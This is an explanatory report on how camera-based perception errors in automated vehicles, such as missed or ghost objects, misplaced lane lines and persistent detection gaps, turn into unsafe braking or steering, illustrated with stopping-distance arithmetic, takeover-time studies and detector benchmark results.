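# How Computer-Vision Errors Lead to Unsafe Driving in Automated Vehicles

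## How an automated vehicle sees the road, and the ways it can be wrong

An automated vehicle uses computer vision, which extracts information from images, to turn camera pictures into a description of the lanes, vehicles, people and signs around it. Other software steers, accelerates and brakes according to that description. If the description is wrong, the car can follow a line out of its lane, drive into something the description omits, or brake when nothing is in the way. The danger depends partly on whether a person is watching the road and can correct the mistake.

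### Who watches the road

Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The scale comes from SAE International, an association of engineers, which published it with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). At Level 2, which this reference calls driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, usually by centring the car in its lane and keeping a distance from the car ahead. The driver must watch the road throughout. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a chart from a public-education campaign, drivers are still driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering.

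An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task, including watching the road. The term covers Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system alerts them, and the system has to keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless taxi, needs nobody to take over, but it works only within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light it was designed for. Level 5 would have no such limits.

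The level describes which tasks belong to the driver and which to the system, regardless of how well either performs them. A driver who reads messages while a Level 2 system steers is still responsible for watching for whatever the cameras miss. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a newer kind of product, often labelled "L2++", that drives nearly all of a city journey under supervision. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the best-known example. The driver remains responsible, though on most trips they may have nothing to correct. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it intervenes only for a moment, but it relies on the same kinds of sensor and can make the same mistakes.

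### From camera frame to steering wheel

A single frame from a forward camera is a grid of numbers recording brightness and colour. A detector, normally a neural network trained on labelled pictures, searches the grid for things it has learned to recognise. Its early layers respond to edges, textures and simple shapes, and later layers combine these into objects. For each object the detector typically returns a box, a type such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real objects. Other parts of the software mark the lane lines and the surface the car can drive on.

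A flat image does not directly show distance, so the software estimates it from cues such as an object's apparent size or where it meets the road. A tracker then links the boxes around an object from one frame to the next. If a car's box grows slightly in each frame, the tracker can work out how fast the gap is closing. It can also keep track of an object that the detector misses for a frame or two. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that one missed detection may cause only a momentary lack of braking, which harder braking later makes up for. If the detector keeps missing the same obstacle as the car approaches, there may be no room left to compensate.

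The results go into the world model. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes its usual form as a list of objects, one for each road user or other movable object nearby. The world model also includes lanes, signs and the car's own position. A prediction module forecasts where the objects will go over the next several seconds, a planner chooses a path and speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. In this modular design, the planner uses only the world model, not the camera images, so it cannot notice an object that the earlier stages left out. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and potentially a collision.

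Most driverless vehicles add other sensors, such as lidar, which measures the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings with laser pulses, and radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar's measurements are precise, radar works through the rain, fog and dust that obscure cameras, and cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also stores detailed maps, so its cars have the layout of a road before they reach it.

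When a vehicle uses several kinds of sensors, its software must decide what to do when they disagree. If radar detects something in the lane and the camera does not, following the radar will sometimes make the vehicle brake for nothing, while following the camera will sometimes make it hit a real obstacle. Maps can also cause errors because they go out of date. Waymo cites its mileage as proof that cameras alone are not enough, but its record includes no camera-only fleet for comparison. Tesla relies on cameras alone, and Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that the hardware for a Waymo vehicle costs roughly ten times as much as that for a comparable Tesla.

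A different design replaces much of this chain with one network that turns sensor data into steering and acceleration commands. Developers train it to imitate human drivers, then refine it with rewards for safe behaviour, including in simulated emergencies. Because they train the whole network together, it can learn whatever internal representation works best for driving, and engineers don't have to define a list of objects in advance. Tesla moved to this approach with version 12 of FSD in 2024.

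Such systems are usually called "end-to-end", a term that covers a wide range of designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that many of them still have considerable internal structure and differ from older designs mainly because developers train all the parts towards the final driving behaviour. Waymo's network still produces a readable set of objects and road features. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the car can check these while driving. A separate safety layer also checks each proposed path. Without readable outputs, an engineer investigating why a car failed to brake for a pedestrian may be unable to tell whether the network detected the pedestrian.

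### The kinds of perception error

A perception error is a difference between the car's world model and the road. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, looked for such differences in 32 public videos of test drives by comparing the view of the street with the car's display. In one video, a traffic-light pole beside the road is missing from the display. The display may not show everything the software has registered, so a missing object may not be a perception error.

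A *missed object*, or false negative, is an object on the road that is absent from the system's world model. Fu and colleagues also fed the same simulated traffic to three driving systems. Baidu's Apollo detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path, while another system detected the same cyclist earlier. Apollo was using lidar to find objects in this set-up, so such errors are not limited to cameras. Of the 42 wrong outputs in these simulations, 23 were missed objects, and 17 of those came from openpilot, a camera-based system meant for highways that the researchers ran at a city crossroads. These results show which errors can occur, but not how often they occur in ordinary driving.

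A *ghost object*, or false positive, is an object that appears in the vehicle's world model but isn't on the road. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. Drivers call this phantom braking.

*Misclassification* occurs when the software detects an object but gives it the wrong type, such as labelling a pedestrian a cyclist. The label matters because prediction software may predict that a cyclist will move faster than a pedestrian and keep to the road. In a *wrong position* error, the software identifies an object correctly but puts it in the wrong place. For example, a parked lorry that juts into the lane may appear half a metre further to the side than it is, so the planned path clips its corner. Errors in size and speed have similar effects. In one of the simulations, Apollo overestimated the size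 of the vehicle in front, which could cause sudden braking on a road.

The software may miss a lane line where the paint has worn away, or it may find a line and assign it to the wrong lane. Where an exit splits from a motorway, a system that mistakes the exit's marking for the edge of its own lane will steer towards the wedge of pavement between the two roads. A Tesla on Autopilot crashed in such a wedge in Mountain View, California, in 2018.

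A *misread sign* is one whose content the vehicle gets wrong, such as a speed limit of 30 that it records in its world model as 80. Radar and lidar offer little protection because the vehicle reads signs with its camera, so a stored map is often the only way to catch the error.

The remaining kind of error occurs when the system cannot see part of the scene and does not detect the problem. Low sun, fog or dirt on the lens can wipe out part of an image, and a detector that finds nothing there returns the same result as it would for an empty road. Degradation-detection software is supposed to recognise the difference and warn the driver or limit the system. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's software does this. In a letter to the company, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), investigators asked about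 FSD's potential failure to detect reduced visibility and alert the driver in time to respond.

### A faded line in low sun

Suppose a car with Level 2 assistance is heading west on a motorway late on a winter afternoon. The right-hand lane line has nearly worn away, and glare makes the asphalt look about as bright as the remaining paint. The lane detector loses the line, and the car drifts to the right even though nothing in it is broken.

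ISO 21448, the standard for dangers of this sort, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. In the standard's terms, the detector's weakness with faint lines is a *functional insufficiency*, the worn paint and glare together are the *triggering condition* that activates it, and the drift is the *hazardous behaviour*. Engineers can also leave a gap in the specification itself, for example by omitting an uncommon road sign from the list of signs the system must handle.

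Hazardous behaviour causes harm only if there is something to hit and, at Level 2, the driver fails to correct the drift. Many cars have a camera that monitors the driver's attention, but it has insufficiencies of its own. In an ISO example, harm occurs only when the driver is inattentive, the camera fails to detect this, and the road triggers the steering error, all in the same stretch of driving.

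If the forward camera had failed instead, the same lane line would be missing from the world model, but the cause would be a broken part, which falls under ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety. According to the *Taxonomy*, a simple lane-keeping system should then display a malfunction message and switch itself off, and the driver should take over steering at once. Engineers have long-established ways of finding broken parts, including circuits that check memory for errors and timers that detect when a program has stopped. These methods may not catch the error when glare makes a lane detector miss a line.

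Hoss and colleagues give another reason why the older standard, ISO 26262, fits perception badly. It assumes that engineers can fully specify what a component should do, but nobody can describe everything a pedestrian might look like. The closest thing to a specification is the set of images used for training.

The gap affects how much scrutiny a component gets. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, consider a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If perception wrongly judges the lane markings and the road to be suitable, the feature invites the driver to let go when it is unsafe. The feature fell outside the safety-critical ratings of ISO 26262 because the driver remains in charge, but their SOTIF analysis found a hazard that could cause severe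 injuries and called for further assessment. Engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm did this analysis on paper and did not measure how often the error occurs.

### Errors of perception and errors of decision

A car can also detect a hazard and respond to it badly. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that was potentially too deep to cross, slowed down, and continued. Waymo decided on a recall four days later. This appears to be a decision error, but perception may also have contributed, since "potentially" could mean that the car had no firm estimate of the water's depth.

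An automated vehicle can detect a person correctly and still fail to predict what they will do. Fu and colleagues describe a car that was turning right at a T-junction. Its cameras correctly detected and tracked a pedestrian, but the software did not predict that the pedestrian would cross. The car did not slow, and the human driver took over. Their classification counts wrong predictions as "world model" errors, along with missed and ghost objects, so a count of world-model errors under their scheme is larger than a count of perception errors.

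The distinction between perception errors and errors in prediction or planning also affects what investigators can prove. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that perception can be checked against a true answer, such as whether a cyclist was there. Prediction and planning have no such answer and can only be judged against a range of plausible futures and a view of what good driving would have been. An investigator with a recording of the road and a log of the car's world model can show that the car missed an obstacle. To show that it decided wrongly, the investigator also needs a standard for what it should have done.

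## How a perception error becomes an unsafe manoeuvre: the arithmetic

Most perception errors do not affect how a car drives. The software can place a lane line half a metre off for one frame, or miss a parked van for a tenth of a second, without passengers noticing. An error becomes dangerous when it is large enough, or lasts long enough, to use up the car's safety margin. The short calculations below show roughly when that happens. Their numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular model. Unless stated otherwise, the car is travelling at 71 mph (31.7 metres per second) on a motorway.

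### A misplaced lane line

Lane-centring systems commonly steer towards the midpoint between the left and right lane lines. *End-to-End Deep Learning of Lane Detection and Path Prediction* (2021) finds that point by averaging the positions of the two lines in the camera image, and *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses the same rule to steer a simulated car with openpilot's controller. If the detector misplaces one line by a distance d, the midpoint moves by d/2. If it misplaces both by d, the midpoint moves by d when the errors are in the same direction and does not move when they are in opposite directions. For this reason, *LSM* (2024), which proposes a safety score for lane detectors, measures the error in the centre line rather than in each lane line.

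A 2 m wide car centred in a 3.6 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side. If the software misplaces one lane line by 0.4 m, the car moves over by 0.2 m, which many drivers would not notice. An error of 1.6 m in one line moves the car by 0.8 m and puts its wheels at the edge of the lane.

Errors that large can happen when the software picks the wrong line. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) describes a detector that misses the car's own left line but finds the left line of the next lane over. The steering software may then treat the farther line as its own. That line is a full lane width (3.6 m) farther left, so the target moves 1.8 m left and the middle of the car ends up on the real lane line. A check on lane width could catch this mistake, because the detected lane would be 7.2 m wide. The check is harder to apply where a lane really widens,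 such as before an exit.

The direction of the lines matters too. If the software gets the lane's direction wrong by 2 degrees and the car follows it, the car drifts sideways at 31.7 × sin 2°, or about 1.1 metres per second, and uses up its 0.8 m in about 0.7 seconds. At 30 mph this would take 1.7 seconds. If the error lasts for only one frame, at 20 frames a second, the car drifts about 5 cm before the next correct frame brings it back. *LSM* therefore counts a centre-line error only if it continues over a minimum distance.

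The usual scores for lane detectors leave out most of this geometry. Sato and Chen note that a widely used test counts a point on a lane line as correct if it falls within 20 pixels of the true position, however far the point is from the car. The test also gives the lines of neighbouring lanes the same weight as those of the car's own lane. When they simulated steering with several detectors on ordinary footage, the detectors with better scores tended to keep the lane worse, with correlations of −0.55 or stronger.

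### An obstacle recognised too late

If the software needs 0.5 seconds to react to an obstacle, a car at 31.7 metres per second covers 16 m before it starts to slow. Braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, takes another 84 m (the speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate), so the car needs about 100 m to stop.

Now suppose the software first recognises a stationary lorry at 60 m. After the delay, 44 m remain for braking. The car hits the lorry at √(31.7² − 2 × 6 × 44), which is about 22 metres per second, or 49 mph. It still has nearly half of its original kinetic energy.

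The impact speed of a braking car depends only on how many more metres it needed to stop, and equals √(2 × 6 × shortfall) in metres per second. A shortfall of 1 m means an impact at 8 mph, and 10 m means about 25 mph. A few metres of detection range can therefore make the difference between a harmless stop and a serious crash. If a wet road halves the braking rate, the stopping distance rises to about 183 m, so the camera has to recognise the lorry from almost twice as far away, through rain.

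In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology applied this kind of calculation to a car approaching a stop sign. For a car travelling at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time, their formula gives a stopping distance of 25.84 m on dry asphalt and 50.72 m on wet. They then simulated the approach, averaged the confidence of five object detectors, and required that average to reach 0.75 before the car came within stopping distance of the sign.

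The detectors passed this test in many of the simulated approaches. In one clear-weather run, however, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. Average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and rose above 0.75 only within about 13.5 m of the sign. The car would travel 13.4 m during the reaction time alone, so it would reach the sign at almost full speed. The detectors were general-purpose models not trained specifically for driving, so these distances are weak evidence of how production cars would perform.

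### Errors that last

A detector that misses an obstacle in 5% of frames will very rarely lose it for a full second if each miss is independent of the last. At ten frames a second, a one-second gap takes ten misses in a row, and the chance of that is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion.

Now suppose another detector works perfectly in clear conditions but finds nothing in glare, and that glare affects 5% of approaches. It also misses 5% of frames, but its chance of missing ten in a row on any given approach is one in 20. The two detectors have the same average accuracy, although the second is far more dangerous.

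Real detectors are somewhere between these extremes. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, point out that whether a detector finds an object depends mostly on the object and its surroundings, which hardly change from one frame to the next. A black car that reflects little laser light will still reflect little a tenth of a second later, and glare and fog also last for many frames.

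In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) worked out how many missed detections it would take to cause a crash when an automated car is braking for a stopped car. Their car uses lidar at ten frames a second and drives at up to 40 km/h. In the worst case, the car speeds up while braking is interrupted, and a crash becomes unavoidable after 0.48 seconds, or about five frames. The tracker keeps an object in the world model until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so the detector must miss the stopped car at least 14 times.

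In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of uncrowded frames. Salay and colleagues treated the misses as independent, allowed for sampling error, and calculated that the chance of 14 or more misses during an approach was at most about one in 10,000. Nearly 90% of that probability came from crowded scenes. The measured miss rate there was slightly lower, at 4.5%, but with only 67 crowded frames they had to allow for a true rate as high as 11%.

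The assumption that misses are independent fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of a kind the detector never recognises, the average miss rate would rise only from 5.2% to 5.3%, but the chance of a dangerous run of misses would be at least one in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit.

Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) support the point about duration. They replaced Apollo's perception software with a model that omitted the vehicle ahead for periods of varying length. Apollo avoided more collisions as the share of time in which the vehicle was detected rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more.

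Brief gaps were dangerous in a different test, in which a pedestrian crossed the road. Each time Apollo lost track of the pedestrian, it could treat the next detection as a new person, with no earlier positions from which to calculate walking speed. As the chance of losing track in each frame approached 50%, Apollo failed to predict the pedestrian's path and did not brake.

A tracker that keeps undetected objects in the world model for too long creates ghost objects, and one that drops them too soon loses real cars. Motro and Ghosh give an example in which the tracker assigns a 99.9% probability to a car's existence, and the detector then misses the car three times. If the tracker assumes that each miss has an independent 5% chance, the probability falls to 11%. If it allows for misses that persist, the probability falls only to 87.5%.

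Dropping a real car too soon delays braking even if the detector finds it again. In highway runs reported by *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds, and the controller treated it as a new object when it returned. Emergency braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. At 71 mph, a car travels 19 m in 0.6 seconds. With that delay, a car that would otherwise have stopped just in time would hit the vehicle ahead at about 34 mph.

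The same problem affects figures for lane detection. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, show that the share of time in which a car reports no lane lines depends on both how often outages start and how long they last. A car that loses the lines 1% of the time might lose them for one second in every 100, or for 36 seconds once an hour. At 71 mph, it would travel about 32 m during each outage in the first case and more than a kilometre in the second.

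Safety targets set a maximum rate, per hour of driving, for failures that could lead to unsafe behaviour. Hoss and colleagues cite a proposed target for perception of one such failure in ten million hours. At ten frames a second, that is 360 billion frames. Engineers cannot tell from a per-frame score of 95%, or even 99.9%, whether a system meets the target unless they also know which misses occur together and which could lead to unsafe behaviour.

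### How sure to be before braking

The software gives each possible obstacle a confidence score and must choose whether to brake. Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real, M the harm from failing to brake for a real obstacle, and F the harm from braking when nothing is there. Braking is the better choice when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + M). If a missed obstacle is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever p is above 1%.

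A detector's score is not automatically a probability, and when real obstacles are rare, even an accurate detector's alarms are mostly false. Both facts weaken the apparent case for a very low threshold. Suppose a car drives a million kilometres on motorways and meets ten real obstacles in its lane and a million harmless things that look a little like one, such as overhead signs, shadows and vehicles parked on the shoulder.

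Suppose a car encounters ten real obstacles and a million harmless things. With a low detection threshold, the system might catch 99% of the obstacles and brake for one harmless thing in 1,000, giving 1,000 false alarms and almost no misses. With a high threshold, it might catch 70% of the obstacles and brake for one harmless thing in 100,000, giving ten false alarms and three misses. If each miss counts as 99 false alarms, the total is about 1,010 for the low threshold and 307 for the high one, so the high threshold scores better even though it lets the car drive into three obstacles.

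The result reverses where hazards are common, such as on city streets where pedestrians step into the road. With 1,000 real obstacles in the same distance, the low threshold costs about 2,000 and the high one nearly 30,000.

High speed makes the choice harder because the system has to decide from farther away. With the same delay and braking rate, a car needs about 22 m to stop from 30 mph and 100 m from 71 mph. At 100 m, an obstacle covers about one-twentieth as many pixels as at 22 m. Confidence normally rises as the car gets closer, so a higher threshold also means later braking. At 71 mph, the car travels 3.2 m for each tenth of a second the system waits for a clearer view.

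Phantom braking can also cause a rear-end collision, and the risk depends on how long the false detection lasts, as it does for a missed detection. Suppose another car is following one second behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. If the front car brakes for one second and then releases the brakes, the 32 m gap shrinks by about 9 m. If the false detection persists and the front car keeps braking, the second car hits it at a closing speed of about 20 mph.

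*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a braking rule for a simulated driving competition. One early version triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also braked in 29 of 46 runs in which nothing was wrong. Most of the false alarms came from cars parked at the kerb, whose detection boxes extended into the planned path. The competition did not penalise being hit from behind, so cautious braking was a better strategy there than it would be on a real road.

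*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake that acts only when a danger persists over several sensor scans. In simulations with crossing traffic, it braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, or 76%, and in 1.12% of the trials that needed no braking. At that rate, if a city car had 100 encounters a day that needed no braking, it would make about one needless emergency stop daily.

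A threshold that works in daylight may work badly at night. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tested a system in which a camera checks what the radar has detected. With the same low threshold, about 77% of the camera's confirmations were correct in daytime driving and 27% in the evening, when street lights and reflective surfaces caused false confirmations. The system still caught every obstacle in the evening, but a threshold high enough to remove the false confirmations would have made it miss many real obstacles.

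Designers can also reduce the harm that perception errors cause. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that emergency braking systems were tuned to give very few false alarms, which meant more misses, and worked only at low speeds because false braking was more dangerous at high speed. It proposes braking earlier and more gently, so that a false alarm does less harm and the system can use a lower threshold. Ford's adaptive cruise control, discussed again in the crash investigations, reflects the same trade-off. According to NHTSA, it is designed not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or above. A planner can also slow down for uncertain detections instead of ignoring them until they pass a threshold. Some of the simulated crashes described later happened because the planner did not do this.

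### What a late warning leaves

When the automated system cannot handle a situation, a person has to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers, mostly at Level 3. One analysis it cites found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a warning timed for the average driver will be too late for them.

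The table compares a car that brakes by itself after 0.5 seconds with one that only warns its driver, who brakes after 2.7 seconds. Both cars are travelling at 71 mph and brake at 6 metres per second squared.

| Distance to the obstacle at recognition or warning | System brakes after 0.5 s | Driver brakes after 2.7 s |
|---|---|---|
| 180 m | Stops | Stops |
| 150 m | Stops | Hits at 34 mph |
| 120 m | Stops | Hits at 54 mph |
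| 100 m | Stops with almost no room left | Hits at 64 mph |
| 80 m | Hits at 34 mph | Hits at 71 mph |
| 60 m | Hits at 49 mph | Hits at 71 mph |

Experiments often give distracted drivers 7 seconds of warning, which is 222 m at this speed. Liang and colleagues report evidence that this may be too short for most drivers in real conditions. They found that the warning times recommended by earlier studies were, on average, about 6 seconds longer than drivers took to begin acting. Drivers need those extra seconds to understand the situation and complete the manoeuvre. However, they may mistake a warning that comes much too early for a false alarm.

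Drivers of Level 2 cars are already supposed to be watching the road. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 real takeovers. In 65.6% of those involving braking or steering, the driver began to intervene before the assistance switched off. The danger often continued to grow after the switch-off. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the minimum time to collision (how long the cars would take to meet if neither changed speed) was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

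Steering errors leave even less time. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) cites a California driving handbook that allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and another 0.75 to 1 second to react. These figures are for braking, and the paper assumes that taking over the steering wheel takes about as long. With the 2-degree error from the earlier example, the car reaches the lane line in 0.7 seconds, and after 2.5 seconds it has moved almost entirely into the next lane. The heading error would have to stay below about 0.6 degrees for a driver with that reaction time to keep the car in its lane.

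*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulated drivers with different reaction times trying to correct deliberately induced faults. For steering faults, drivers who reacted in 1 second prevented 77.5% of the accidents, while those who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. For faults in the measured distance to the vehicle ahead, the share fell less, from 53% to 42%.

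These times all apply when something prompts the driver to act, but a system that has missed a lane line may give no warning. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a study in which the automation switched off without warning and 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment on silent lane-keeping failures in which drivers who were busy with something else responded more slowly and left the lane more often.

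Production cars do not always give a warning either. Yang and colleagues compared the lane-detection status shown to drivers in 13 car models with the confidence of a separate camera system viewing the same road. They estimated that the cars reported lost lines in only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to detect. They used a statistical model because no one can directly observe what a manufacturer's software detects. When the status still showed "detected" despite the separate system's low confidence, and the driver was not steering, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when the two systems agreed.

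## Tests on recorded images: what degrades lane and object detection

To find out what causes perception errors, researchers usually run a detector on recorded pictures in which people have marked every car, pedestrian or lane line, and count how often its output matches the marks. In these open-loop tests, the detector's output doesn't control a vehicle, so a mistake in one picture has no effect on the next. The tests are cheap and easy to repeat. Researchers can also darken or blur the same pictures, or add artificial dirt, and measure how far the score falls.

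### How the scores work

Suppose the pictures contain five cars and the detector draws six boxes, listed here in order of confidence:

| Confidence | Is there a car in the box? |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.70 | No |
| 0.60 | Yes |
| 0.40 | No |
| 0.30 | Yes |

If the software discards boxes below 0.5, four remain, and three of them contain cars. *Precision*, the share of remaining boxes that contain cars, is 3/4, or 75%. *Recall*, the share of real cars that the detector found, is 3/5, or 60%. The *F1 score* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 67%. With a threshold of 0.2, all six boxes remain, precision falls to 67%, recall rises to 80%, and F1 rises to 73%.

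*Average precision* (AP) does not depend on choosing a threshold. The detector finds the first two cars without a false alarm, so precision there is 100%. It finds the third only with one false alarm (75% precision) and the fourth only with two in total (67%). It never finds the fifth, which counts as zero. The average over the five cars is 68%.

Detection scores depend on what counts as finding a car. In KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes from Karlsruhe, a detected box counts as correct only if the area it shares with the true box is at least 70% of the area the two cover together. A box of the right size that is a little over 18% of its width too far to one side fails, and the test records both a missed car and a false alarm. On a car 1.8 m wide, that is an error of about 32 cm, and a vehicle coming up behind would still brake for the car.

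Lane tests work in a similar way, with each lane line as one object. CULane, the most common test set, treats a line as a strip 30 pixels wide and usually requires the detected and true strips to overlap by 50%, so two parallel strips match if they are offset by no more than 10 pixels. At 75% overlap, the limit is about 4 pixels. Scores drop quickly as the required overlap rises. *SIGMA-Lane* (2026), a detector for video, reaches an F1 of 0.838 on CULane at 50% overlap and 0.591 at 80%.

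### Cameras that fail

Ceccarelli and Secci's *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* (2022) lists 26 ways a car's front camera can fail, covering the lens, the body, the colour filter, the image sensor, and the processor that turns the sensor's raw data into a picture. Some failures, such as water in the body, can leave the car with no picture, but most alter the picture instead. Ceccarelli and Secci had no data on how often each failure happens, so they could not rate the risks credibly. Instead, they measured how much each failure degrades detection.

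Ceccarelli and Secci wrote a software library that imitates camera failures, for example by laying an image of scratches over a picture to simulate a scratched lens. They applied 130 combinations of failure and strength to KITTI images and ran six car detectors on the results. Four of the detectors use a single camera. The other two use a stereo pair, and for these they damaged the pictures from only one of the two cameras.

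| Part | Failure | Effect on car detection |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Much too dark or too bright | Severe for all six detectors |
| Lens | Blur | At a moderate setting, no detector kept an AP above 60% |
| Lens | Scratches, dirt | Mostly within 5% of the clean score |
| Lens | Flare | Single-camera detectors lost 27 to 32 points; stereo detectors lost at most 13 |
| Lens or body | Ice, condensation | Severe when it covers much of the picture |
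| Colour filter | No colour | AP below 10% for the single-camera detectors |
| Image sensor | Faint bands, dead pixels | At most 4 points lost |
| Processor | Uncorrected colour fringes | Severe in general, for stereo detectors too |
| Processor | Uncorrected noise | Steady loss as the noise grows |

Changes that leave an image easy for a person to read can still greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. Cars are still easy to make out at the blur setting in the table, and a driver could manage well with a black-and-white picture. None of the six detectors had trained on pictures with altered colours, which probably explains much of the drop in accuracy when colour was removed. Without colour, one stereo detector lost only 3% of its AP for flat boxes, while the other's AP fell sharply.

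Some of the results come from the test method. To imitate a processor that does not merge its raw colour data, the library produced a larger image than the original. Four detectors then scored zero and one could not run, possibly because of the change in size. Small differences in score also mean little, because some detectors did slightly better on damaged images than on clean ones. The detectors are old, and their scores are now only of historical interest. Still, none of the six was much more robust than the others, although their designs differ considerably.

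Ceccarelli and Secci found that dirt had a mild effect, but that result depends on the dirt they chose. *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) takes a large public set of driving images and adds dirt and water blur at three strengths each, along with scratches and a fog-like film. The film's shapes come from WoodScape, a set of images that researchers use to train software to recognise a dirty lens.

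Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, found imprecise labels and data leakage in WoodScape. Data leakage means that information from the test pictures gets into the training set, so a detector can score well partly because it was trained on nearly the same pictures. Published scores for degradation detection software may therefore be too high if they are based on WoodScape pictures.

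### What makes a pedestrian hard to find

Detectors also miss pedestrians when the camera is working properly. In *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2022), Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues at Volkswagen compared 21 possible reasons. They trained six detectors on more than 200,000 computer-generated images, then trained five of them further on 3,500 real images. For each pedestrian, they recorded factors such as distance, brightness and the share of the body blocked from view, and checked how recall changed with each factor. They used recall rather than precision because precision depends on false alarms, which can't be assigned to individual pedestrians.

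Recall may be poor for very dark pedestrians because of the darkness itself or because the training set contains few of them. A simple correlation can't separate these causes, so Bayzidi and colleagues plotted recall against each factor along with the number of examples at each value. They kept a factor only if recall varied with the factor itself, not just with the number of examples.

Nine factors passed the test. Occlusion, meaning how much of the person is hidden, had the strongest effect. The others were distance, height in the picture, crowding, fog, wet roads, and edge sharpness, measured separately across the whole picture, around the person's outline and in the background. Sharpness around the outline is low for somebody in a black jacket in front of a dark building. This measure correlated weakly with recall and passed only because the graph showed a clear relationship, so the selection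 rests partly on judgement. Brightness, contrast and lens flare failed, but Bayzidi and colleagues advise against dismissing them until someone repeats the analysis with a better-balanced training set.

The nine factors overlap. For example, a person twice as far away appears half as tall in the image, so distance and height in the image largely measure the same thing. Evidence on fog and wet roads comes only from the generated images, because the real ones aren't labeled for these conditions. The study also left out pedestrians more than 50 m away, so it covers the distances needed to brake from city speeds but not from motorway speeds.

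Detector size also affected accuracy. On the real images, the four larger object detectors reached an AP of 80% to 83%, while a small one reached 44%. The small one processed 97 images a second, compared with 10 to 16 for the others. A carmaker with a modest onboard computer faces the same trade-off between accuracy and speed.

More recent detectors still have trouble with hidden objects and poor light. In the stop-sign tests described earlier, Vassilev and colleagues simulated 972 approaches, varying the cloud, rain, fog, occlusion and position of the sun. Of the weather settings, dense fog and a low sun or darkness did the most harm, and hiding part of the sign delayed recognition further. Simulated images are cleaner than real ones, with simplified weather and no motion blur.

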